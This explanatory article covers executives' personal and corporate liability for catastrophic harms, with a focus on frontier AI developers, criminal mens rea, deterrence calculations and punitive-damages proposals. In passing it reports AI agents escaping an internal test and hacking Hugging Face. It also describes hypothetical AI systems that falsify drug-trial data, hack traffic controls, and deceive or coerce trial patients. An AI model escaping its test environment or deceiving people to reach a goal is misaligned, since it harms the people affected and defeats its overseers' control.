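# Personal liability of executives for catastrophic safety risks: criminal penalties, piercing the corporate veil and liability insurance

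## How the law divides responsibility between a company and the people who run it

Executive liability is the legal responsibility that directors and senior managers bear as individuals for harm connected with their company's business. Penalties can include prison or payments from their own money, in addition to any liability of the company itself. The distinction between personal and company liability matters most for catastrophic risks, which are risks of mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because a loss of that size can exceed everything the company and its managers own. Legislatures and courts developed most of the rules for older hazards, such as those from mines, food and banks. Much of the current debate is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

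Suppose a manufacturer's safety team sends the chief executive a memo about a product due out next month. The engineers estimate about a 2 per cent chance of one particular failure, which they expect would kill around 500 people. Three more months of testing would show whether that failure will happen. The chief executive reads the memo but worries that a competitor will take the market during the delay. The company releases the product on schedule at the chief executive's decision, and it fails, killing 500 people.

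The families of the dead can sue the company, and they can also sue the chief executive if they can show that the executive personally took part in the wrong. A prosecutor can charge the company, the chief executive or both. A regulator can seek penalties. The shareholders, whose shares have collapsed, can sue the chief executive on the company's behalf for ignoring the memo. If the company runs out of money, the families may also try to hold its owners liable.

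### The company as a separate person

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, commit wrongs and owe debts in its own name, and its shareholders do not owe those debts.

The leading English case is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1896. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had sold his solvent business in 1892 to a new company that he ran as managing director. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, its unsecured creditors stood to lose £7,733. The lower courts held Salomon liable for that sum, and the Court of Appeal called the arrangement a mere scheme to trade with limited liability. The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Halsbury reasoned that once Salomon had validly registered the company, it owned the business and he did not, and courts had to treat it "like any other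 independent person", whatever its founder's motives.

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can generally lose only what they paid for their shares. Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, sets out this rule in its *General Corporation Law*. Shareholders are not liable for the corporation's debts unless its charter makes them liable or they become liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts".

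In the invented case, if courts valued each death at $10 million, the company would owe $5 billion. Suppose it has $2 billion. Even if the families collect all of that, $3 billion of their loss goes unpaid, and the shareholders keep their houses and other investments. Salomon's lawyers answered complaints of this kind by saying that nobody had obliged the creditors to trust the company, and that they could have found out who held its shares. That is a fair reply to a leather supplier, but a much weaker one to the 500 families, who never chose to extend the company credit.

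When a shareholder is another company, the same rule protects that parent company. US federal courts start from the principle that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiaries do. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's guide *United States* (2021), the exceptions require the subsidiary to be the parent's agent or "alter ego", a company with no real existence apart from its owner. A firm can therefore put a dangerous activity in a thinly funded subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019), a study of industrial pollution, explains that if liability truly is limited, the parent of a subsidiary with a toxic site pays none of the clean-up cost above the value of the subsidiary's assets.

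Limited liability protects people as shareholders, so it does not protect a chief executive as a decision-maker. Executives have a narrower protection, in that their position alone does not make them liable. New York State courts have held that a director or officer is not liable for the company's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) merely for holding the position, but one who commits or takes part in a tort is liable to the people it injures. The UK Supreme Court considered the same subject in *Lifestyle Equities C.V. v Ahmed* (2024), a trade mark dispute. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys's summary of the judgment, neither a company's separate legal personality nor limited liability justifies letting directors escape liability for their own torts.

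Contracts work differently. In *White Wilson Medical Center* (1986), a Florida appeal court explained that officers are not liable for the company's contracts unless they signed as individuals or there are grounds for disregarding the company altogether. They may still be liable for their own torts, including those committed while doing their jobs. Although an unpaid supplier will usually have no claim against the chief executive personally, a bereaved family may have one.

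### Civil and criminal cases

The families and the prosecutor would be bringing different kinds of case, with different things to prove and different results if they win.

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The people harmed; shareholders on the company's behalf; sometimes a public agency | Normally a public prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
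| State of mind | Often ordinary carelessness; sometimes none | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness; sometimes criminal negligence; for some regulatory offences, none |
| Sanction | Damages, court orders, civil penalties | Prison for individuals; fines, probation and a public conviction for individuals or companies |
| Can someone else pay? | Often the company or an insurer, within limits | Nobody can serve another person's sentence; the company can often pay legal costs and sometimes a fine |
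| What the result is for | Mainly compensation | Condemnation and restraint |

The U.S. Supreme Court explained why the civil and criminal standards of proof differ in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital. In an ordinary dispute over money, society has little stake in which side wins, so the parties share the risk of a mistaken verdict roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of that risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The same memo could therefore be enough for a civil judgment against the chief executive but not for a conviction. Some courts require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, in civil cases alleging fraud.

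The Court also remarked that the criminal standard works because it deals with "specific, knowable facts". One such fact is whether the chief executive read the memo. It is harder to settle beyond reasonable doubt whether 2 per cent was the right estimate and whether a responsible manager could have accepted it.

A civil claim for damages also depends on someone choosing to bring it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) considers this a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the wider industry. Prosecutors do not depend on the industry in this way. Slabe argues more broadly that damages only move money between two parties, whereas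 a conviction publicly condemns the conduct, can support an order to withdraw a dangerous product, and can put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme.

Compensation is a weak reason for pursuing an executive after a catastrophe. If the chief executive in the invented case has a fortune of $50 million, taking all of it would cover 1 per cent of the $5 billion. The stronger reason is that the prospect of losing that fortune might affect the decision to release.

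The columns overlap somewhat. A civil penalty goes to the state and is meant to hurt, much like a fine, but an agency can obtain one without a criminal trial, and nobody goes to prison for it.

### What the executive knew

Most crimes have two parts, a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The usual American definitions of these mental states come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code is not itself law, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* points out, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it. New Jersey's *General requirements of culpability* (2022), for instance, follows its wording closely. The mental states are ranked, and a prosecutor who proves a higher one has also proved those below it.

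The highest level of fault is intent, which the Code calls purpose. A person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object". The chief executive did not want anyone to die, so this level does not apply.

The next level of culpability is knowledge, which for a result means awareness that it is "practically certain" to follow. A 2 per cent chance is far below that. If an offence concerns a circumstance instead of a result, awareness that the circumstance exists is enough. The chief executive knew that the tests were unfinished. If a legislature had made it a crime to knowingly release the product before finishing them, the memo would be strong evidence of knowledge, and the prosecutor would not have to argue about the odds of disaster. The executive's level of culpability therefore depends partly on how the legislature wrote the offence.

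For an offence of causing death, the natural level of fault to charge is recklessness. A person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The memo shows that the executive knew of the risk, but the other elements are open to argument. A prosecutor could argue that a one-in-fifty chance of killing 500 people is substantial, because the Code refers to the nature of the risk as well as its degree, and those odds amount to ten expected deaths. The defence would answer that the product's benefits justified the risk, or that every firm in the industry releases products at similar odds, which would make it hard to call the deviation gross.

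This kind of argument has had very different results against warned defendants in two cases described in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford, the company, with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that its executives had known of the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter after her dogs killed a neighbour, following repeated warnings and about thirty earlier incidents. The trial judge thought that murder required her to have known of a high probability of death, but the state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering another person's life was enough. Someone warned of a small chance of a terrible outcome could meet the supreme court's test but not the trial judge's.

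If the memo had instead sat unread in the chief executive's inbox, that would be at most criminal negligence, which means the person *should* have been aware of the risk and failing to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. This is harder to prove than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim, and it is close to what other laws call gross negligence. Prosecutors often cannot rely on it, because under the Code an offence with no stated mental element requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only if the legislature has provided for it. Choosing not to read memos does not always protect an executive, however, because under the rule of wilful blindness, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them.

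Strict liability, the lowest standard, does not require the prosecutor to prove any state of mind. The Code limits it to minor offences and to other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. American law applies it to managers through the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), as Slabe recounts, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they had committed the forbidden act or known about it. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. The doctrine applies to regulatory offences, and whether anything like it could apply to the release of a dangerous product is a separate question.

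### Ways to reach an individual

Criminal prosecution is the most severe route to personal liability. The prosecutor must prove that the executive personally meets the elements of an offence, including any state of mind it requires.

The families' most direct route is the personal participation rule, which makes officers liable for civil wrongs they personally commit or direct. In the personal injury case *Ramos v 24 Cincinatus Corp* (2013), the New York Appellate Division repeated that this holds "regardless of whether the corporate veil is pierced".

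Directors and officers owe the company a duty of oversight, and shareholders can sue over an alleged breach. According to the National Law Review, directors must set up a working system for reporting problems and respond to the "red flags" it produces. Delaware's Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a suit over sexual harassment. The defendant was the company's head of personnel, according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. Because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company rather than directly to the victims.

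Veil piercing makes a company's owner liable for its debts. A court sets aside the company's separate legal identity, typically because someone used the company for fraud or because it was merely the owner's alter ego. Courts don't usually pierce the veil to reach a chief executive who holds no shares.

A regulator or state attorney general can also seek civil penalties against an individual where a statute allows it. They do not have to wait for injured people to sue.

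On 1 June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it wants to hold personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and the state is seeking civil penalties and changes to the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The complaint alleges that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT" and personally chose which features went into production. The participation rule calls for facts of this kind, rather than just a job title. The state would still have to prove these allegations. Although the complaint alleges recklessness, the case is civil, so Altman does not face prison in it.

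### What stands between the executive and the bill

An executive who loses in court may not have to pay, because the company can indemnify them, which means covering their legal costs, settlements or judgments. Delaware's statute, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), allows companies to cover even fines if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. However, a company generally cannot reimburse a judgment that the executive owes to the company itself, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145*.

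An exculpation clause in the company's charter frees directors or officers from paying damages for careless decisions. It applies only to claims by the company and its shareholders, so it would not affect the families' claims. Under the Delaware Code, it also does not protect anyone who acted in bad faith, or officers in any suit on the company's behalf.

Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, pays its leaders' legal costs, settlements and judgments. Delaware companies may buy it even for liabilities they have no power to indemnify.

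### Four views on who should answer

People who accept this description of the law still disagree about what should happen to the chief executive who read the memo. Some would punish executives personally because, they argue, a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and only the person who makes the decision can fear prison.

Others would charge the company, arguing that many people take part in a large firm's safety decisions and that the firm controls the precautions. Slabe proposes a new offence of this kind for AI developers. A company whose system caused serious harm could avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

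A more commercial approach would require companies to insure against the harm they might cause. Insurers, with their own money at stake, would charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them.

The remaining view is that the law should not hold individuals liable, except perhaps when they intended harm. Its supporters expect the threat of personal liability to make managers defensive and secretive, and to drive capable people away from the jobs where safety most depends on them. They would rather rely on regulation and the company's liability.

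## The argument for prison terms and personal fines for executives

People who want to punish executives personally usually begin by arguing that fines on companies are too weak. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects lawsuits over dangerous AI to take years and to end in fines "inconsequential to these companies". Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI*, calls corporate penalties "just another line item". Tsetis co-founded the supplement maker Nutrafol and has invested in two frontier developers, Anthropic and xAI. Both want executives to be held personally accountable, in addition to their companies.

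### Who would face punishment, and for what

Aguirre's proposal covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Building or running such a system would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and the company would be strictly liable for any harm. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The essay's appendixes add criminal penalties for "the most egregious cases", without defining them. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies would then hold off on building full AGI until they could make it safe, "given that their own leadership are the parties at risk".

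Aguirre would make the company strictly liable partly because fault will be hard to trace when many parties contribute to an AI system and nobody fully understands how it works. The same difficulty would arise in a case against an executive, because someone would have to prove gross negligence, which is a kind of fault. Aguirre also accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and that prevention will have to come mostly from regulation. He favours liability partly because legislatures could clarify it sooner.

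Aguirre's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has since drafted a model bill for state legislatures that contains no criminal penalties. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict civil liability for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its definition of a developer appears to include individuals with day-to-day managerial authority over building or releasing models. A chief executive could therefore owe damages without having been careless, which is harsher than Aguirre's standard. Board members without that authority would owe nothing under the bill.

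The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, thinks existing laws are enough if prosecutors will use them. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or to prosecute its developers in the public interest, so he looks to the states. He has in mind disasters well short of human extinction. For example, an AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug, or scramble a bank's records beyond recovery. Baker considers each of these extremely unlikely, but he thinks so many disasters of this size are possible that a serious one will probably happen before long.

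Baker compares AI executives to drunk drivers, whom society jails for knowingly making an accident much more likely. He argues that the executives also know their products are dangerous, so they should face the same treatment if they go ahead "without necessary safeguards".

The drunk-driving comparison supports a somewhat different law from the one Baker mostly describes. A court can jail a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, whereas Baker wants executives to know that they will answer "for any harm caused". An earlier version of his column, *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, is closer to the analogy because it calls for possible criminal penalties for companies that test without appropriate safeguards. Drivers can also look up the legal blood-alcohol limit, but an executive deciding whether to release a model has no comparable number to check.

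Slabe disagrees with Baker about existing law. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he found no offence that directly covered what happened. A human who did the same things would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to base the case on an executive's own recklessness or negligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) would "prosecute CEOs when their products break the law". On its face, that standard depends on what the product did, regardless of what the executive knew or tried to prevent. Tsetis proposes a narrower standard that would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the punishment should be civil or criminal.

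Tsetis also uses his experience at Nutrafol to explain how he expects the threat to work. He writes that his own legal responsibility made him worry about dangers that were not on any safety checklist and gave him a reason to make sure staff brought him problems early. This is one founder's account of his own conduct, and opponents predict that frightened managers will hide problems instead.

### Why a company's own discipline can fall short

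A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to make its staff careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that public punishment of individuals can strengthen that incentive because a company is limited in how it can penalize its employees. It can dismiss them, but they may find other jobs. It can sue them, but it can recover only whatever assets it can find. When the possible harm is much larger than what employees stand to lose, they will generally take too little care, even if the company wants them to take more.

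They illustrate this with a worker who could cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs the worker $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so the care is well worth taking. The worst penalty the company can impose is withholding the worker's pay of about $32,300. Care therefore raises the worker's chance of being paid by three percentage points, which is worth about $970. Because this is less than the $2,000 that care costs, the worker doesn't take it.

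If the state can also fine the worker $100,000 after an accident, pay rises to about $33,300 to cover the risk of the fine, and an accident would cost the worker about $133,300 in all. Three per cent of that is $4,000, which is enough to make taking care worthwhile. The company gains too, because its total cost per worker, including the damages it expects to pay, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's liability by the amount of the fine, so that the two together equal the harm.

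The state can collect more than the company can because it can jail people who do not pay. Someone facing jail has a strong reason to use up their savings and borrow from relatives. If the most they can pay is still too little to make executives careful, the remaining option is a prison sentence. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental harm, likewise treat prison as a second-best measure for cases where a person's limited assets or a statutory cap keeps fines too low. Prison is expensive for society, which has to run the prisons and loses the prisoners' work. It also prevents executives from continuing to make the same decisions, an effect Open Casebook calls incapacitation.

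Polinsky and Shavell would make the company strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. An employee who meets the required standard of care is not punished, so employees have a strong reason to meet it. If everyone does, the threat of prison deters negligence without anyone being imprisoned. This requires courts to judge care accurately. If they sometimes convict careful people, Polinsky and Shavell warn, employees may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile activities, which weakens the case for punishing them.

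The argument also gets stronger when employees expect to escape blame inside the company, perhaps because they can hide what they did or because a whole team was involved. The company would then need an even harsher penalty to make up for the cases it misses. But for the same reasons, prosecutors would often struggle to identify the responsible person.

Two of the paper's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. Polinsky and Shavell thought that even the most senior officers were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps in very large corporations. Tsetis points out that AI leaders can stand to make billions. More importantly, the company in the 1993 model can pay for all the harm it causes, so it wants its employees to be careful. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns. A company that can't pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and it has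 too little reason to want its employees to be careful.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company worth $50 billion can gain $2 billion by releasing a product early. Early release also creates a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The chief executive owns 2 per cent of the company, a holding worth $1 billion.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, gives the usual starting assumption that a risk-neutral person will act if the benefit is greater than the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by its probability. The table applies this to the release.

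| | Gain from early release | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | 2% of $200 billion = $4 billion | Loses $2 billion |
| Company | $2 billion | 2% of $50 billion = $1 billion | Gains $1 billion |
| Executive | $40 million | 2% of $1 billion = $20 million | Gains $20 million |

The release is bad for society, but the company and the executive both expect to profit from it. A larger penalty for the company would not change that, because the company has only $50 billion to lose, whether a court orders it to pay $200 billion or $400 billion.

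A personal fine is not much more effective. If the executive had another $500 million outside the company and a court were certain to take all of it after a disaster, the expected cost would still be only $10 million, half of what is needed to cancel the $20 million gain.

The remaining penalty is prison. If one disaster in ten ends with the executive's conviction, the chance that releasing early leads to prison is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. The threat would outweigh the $20 million only if the executive valued avoiding prison at more than $20 million ÷ 0.002 = $10 billion, which is ten times the value of the executive's whole holding.

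Few people have ever put a price on staying out of prison, so the $10 billion figure is easier to judge as a choice between no risk of prison and a one-in-500 risk that comes with $20 million. Some people would refuse the money. Shavell notes that people who dislike risk fear a large, unlikely fine more than a smaller, likelier one with the same expected value. If the same is true of prison, a cautious executive might be deterred even if they valued avoiding it at well below $10 billion. But founders of risky companies may not be especially cautious.

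The chance of conviction matters as much as the length of the sentence. If one disaster in five led to a conviction, the threshold would fall to $5 billion. A sentence that the executive considered twice as bad would have the same effect, but a sentence twice as long might not, because the later years are far off when the executive makes the decision. Even if conviction were certain after a disaster, the threshold would still be $1 billion, because the disaster has only a 2 per cent chance of happening.

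People with less to gain are easier to deter. Suppose a product manager owns no shares and would get a $200,000 bonus for releasing on time. With the same one-in-500 chance of prison, the bonus would be worth the risk only if the manager valued avoiding prison at less than $100 million. If conviction were certain after a disaster, that threshold would fall to $10 million, and many people would presumably value avoiding a long sentence at more than that. A rule that punished whoever signed the release form could therefore frighten the manager while leaving the founder largely unworried.

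Shareholders could also weaken the threat of prison. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the company raises the worker's pay to cover the risk of a fine, which does no harm because the company still wants the worker to be careful. Here, though, the other shareholders expect to gain $980 million from the release. Suppose the executive values avoiding prison at $15 billion. The expected cost of prison is then $30 million, which prevents the release because the executive expects to make only $20 million from a 2 per cent holding. If the board raises that holding to a little over 3 per cent, the expected profit exceeds $30 million and the release goes ahead.

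Most of the difficulty comes from making punishment depend on a rare disaster. Suppose the law instead punished the early release itself, and one such release in ten led to a conviction whether or not disaster followed. The executive's threshold would drop from $10 billion to $200 million. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would threaten developers with 20 years in prison. That bill similarly targets the development of a dangerous system. Shavell makes the equivalent point that a monetary sanction for the act only has to equal the expected harm, so it can influence people with far smaller assets. In this example the company would owe $4 billion on release, which it can afford and which exceeds the $2 billion it would gain. The drawback, as he says, is that the authorities have to know the probability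 of harm. The example assumes 2 per cent, and people may disagree very widely about that number for a new AI model.

The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the possibility that the disaster would kill the executive too, any of which might matter more than the sums in the table. The calculation also assumes that executives weigh small probabilities correctly, which needs to be checked against the evidence on deterrence.

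### What a conviction adds to damages

Someone could accept all of these figures and still want the executive prosecuted. Slabe's point that damages transfer money without condemning anyone does not depend on how many disasters a prosecution prevents. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) makes a longer argument of this kind, concluding that civil liability cannot condemn as a criminal conviction does. Both arguments are about companies. The 2000 article has to show that a corporation has an identity separate from its owners and managers before the corporation can properly be blamed, a step that is unnecessary for a chief executive.

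Supporters of personal punishment also appeal to equal treatment. Tsetis observes that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally responsible, while one whose decisions contribute to a suicide or a large cyberattack faces no personal legal risk. Sanders argues that an ordinary person who hacked websites or filed fraudulent visa applications would be arrested, so the same standard should apply to AI chief executives. His comparison is weaker than it looks because the ordinary person chose to do those things, while the chief executive may not have known that the company's product was doing them.

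A criminal conviction is meant to express condemnation, which only makes sense for someone who deserves it. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for companies partly because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken that condemnation. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a person facing prison. It supports punishing an executive who read a warning and went ahead, but not one whose product was unlawful despite every reasonable precaution.

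The argument also fits poorly with prosecuting executives only after a disaster. Two chief executives might read the same warning of a 2 per cent risk and both release early. If one product kills hundreds of people and the other causes no harm, a homicide charge could apply only to the first executive, even though both decisions were equally reckless. Baker's drunk driver can be jailed whether or not he hurts anyone.

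## The argument for charging the company rather than its executives

People who would charge the company instead of its executives argue that the company is better placed to discipline those responsible. It employs the people who made the bad decision, holds their emails, and can demote or dismiss them within days, whereas a prosecutor has to investigate from outside and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the company has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to use these advantages, and the state can leave much of the discipline to it.

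Arlen and Kraakman set out a standard version of this argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They admit that if everyone were rational and could pay for the damage they did, the law would rarely need to charge companies, because it could make people pay for their own misconduct. But employees often cannot pay, and the state has to spend heavily to catch them. People also seem to respond more to a small penalty they will probably receive than to a large one they will probably escape, and a company is well placed to impose small, likely penalties. The paper mostly covers what form the company's liability should take. Kraakman discussed the choice between penalizing firms and penalizing their staff in a 1984 article.

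### How liability makes a company police its staff

A company that has to pay for its employees' wrongs can punish those employees itself, and it can make the wrongs harder to commit, for example through financial controls. It can also monitor and investigate its staff and report what it finds to the authorities. Arlen and Kraakman point out that simple strict liability can discourage monitoring and reporting, because a company that investigates may uncover the evidence that convicts it.

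Suppose an employee's offence does $10 million of harm and the authorities detect one such offence in four. A fine of $40 million makes the company's expected fine per offence equal to the harm. If the company then sets up an investigations team that raises the detection rate to one in two, its expected fine per offence doubles to $20 million. Unless the team also stops at least half of the offences, the company pays more in fines than it did before.

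Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for companies that fail to monitor, investigate or report, and a lower one for companies that do all three. With the team in place, the lower penalty would be $20 million, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection. A diligent company would still pay for the harm its business causes, but it would no longer gain by skipping these steps.

A frontier developer's safety tests are investigations of this kind. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on them to discover the risks. A lower penalty for companies that test and report would help, but someone would first have to decide which tests a diligent developer runs. Anthropic told California lawmakers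 in a letter that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research" (quoted in law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*).

### When the harm is larger than the company

The argument depends on the company having enough assets to pay. As the earlier release example showed, raising the penalty has no effect on a company that would already lose everything. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how much care such a party takes.

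In the formal model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. The efficient level of care minimizes the total cost to society:

x + p(x) × h

A strictly liable company with assets of w, where w is less than h, can lose only w. If it is neutral about risk, it minimizes a smaller sum:

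x + p(x) × w

The company therefore takes care as though the harm were w.

The company in the release example is worth $50 billion and could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. Suppose the chance of disaster is inversely proportional to what the company spends on precautions, so that it is 2 per cent at $1 billion and 1 per cent at $2 billion. The efficient choice is to spend $2 billion, which brings the total cost to society (precautions plus expected harm) to $4 billion. But because the company has only $50 billion to lose, it does best by spending $1 billion. This doubles the chance of disaster and raises the total cost to society to $5 billion. If the possible harm were $2 trillion, the company would still spend only $1 billion.

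Such a company may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. These models describe individuals, but Shavell (2005) expects many but not all of their conclusions to apply to firms.

The shortfall in care is smaller if the company is liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. If courts in the example required $2 billion of care, any company worth more than $50 billion would rather meet that standard than risk its assets, even though the disaster could cost far more than it owns.

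Most of the remedies Shavell considers go beyond the company's own liability, such as liability for its owners, direct safety regulation and prison. Anyone who wants to charge only the company therefore needs a different remedy.

### Weil's answer for AI companies

Weil's answer has two parts, and the first is strict liability. Like Aguirre, he would extend the legal category of "abnormally dangerous" activities, which already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, to building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

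This gives up the advantage that negligence has in Shavell's model, but Weil thinks courts examine too little in negligence cases. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed the usual safety steps but not whether it should have held the system back.

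Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. He would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

Strict liability alone does nothing about disasters too large for any company to pay for, and Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, expects these to cause most of the harm from AI. The second part of his answer is to collect the money early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries,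 but the episode also suggests that the company released a system that might have done something far worse, and Weil would make the company pay for that risk too.

In the simplest case, the punitive award is:

(chance of the uncompensable disaster × its harm) ÷ chance of a compensable case

Suppose a system has a 0.0001 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 0.01 chance of causing a smaller harm that leads to a successful lawsuit. The expected harm from the disaster is 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. Dividing that by the 0.01 chance of a successful lawsuit gives an award of $100 billion. The company has a 0.01 chance of paying this award, so its expected payment equals the expected harm from the disaster.

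Weil's fuller formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the award among plaintiffs according to their share of the compensable harm. It also gives more weight to an injury if the precautions needed to prevent it would also have made the disaster less likely. Otherwise a company might escape the awards by eliminating small failures while leaving the large risk in place.

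The formula divides by the compensable harm the company should have expected when it released the system, which is where the 0.01 comes from. But Weil also suggests estimating that quantity from the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would remove most of the deterrent by cutting the award to $1 billion and the company's expected payment to $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm.

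### Whether anyone could pay, and whether courts would allow it

Few companies could pay $100 billion. One worth $50 billion would go bankrupt after paying half, so it would take only as much care as if the disaster cost $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Insurance would not cover the rest. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion.

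The awards are more affordable if small failures are much more common than disasters. In the example, there are 100 lawsuits for every disaster. Weil calculates that with 1,000 lawsuits per disaster, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but he thinks 10 per disaster would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks. The risk of human extinction is even harder to cover. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that US regulators use, eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 1 per cent chance of causing a compensable case, the award would have to be $8 trillion.

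Existing American law would not allow such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a developer could be strictly liable without either. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Constitutional due process also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards well above a single-digit ratio would be valid. If the patients in the drug trial had suffered $50 million of injuries, an award of $100 billion would be 2,000 times their compensation.

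Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make these changes themselves. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, and a statute that gave companies clear notice might satisfy some of the due process concerns. But he conceded that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

Juries would have trouble with the probabilities as well. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank, argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because courts deal with injuries that have occurred. That is a good argument for compensatory damages, but Weil's punitive damages depend on the chance of a disaster that did not occur. In the example, an expert who put that chance at one in 10,000 would support an award of $100 billion, while one who put it at one in 10 million would support $100 million. Weil replies that the awards only need to be about right on average,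 because companies respond to the payment they expect. That seems correct if juries' errors cancel out, but they might not if most juries share a mistaken view of the risk.

### Convicting a company for what its AI system did

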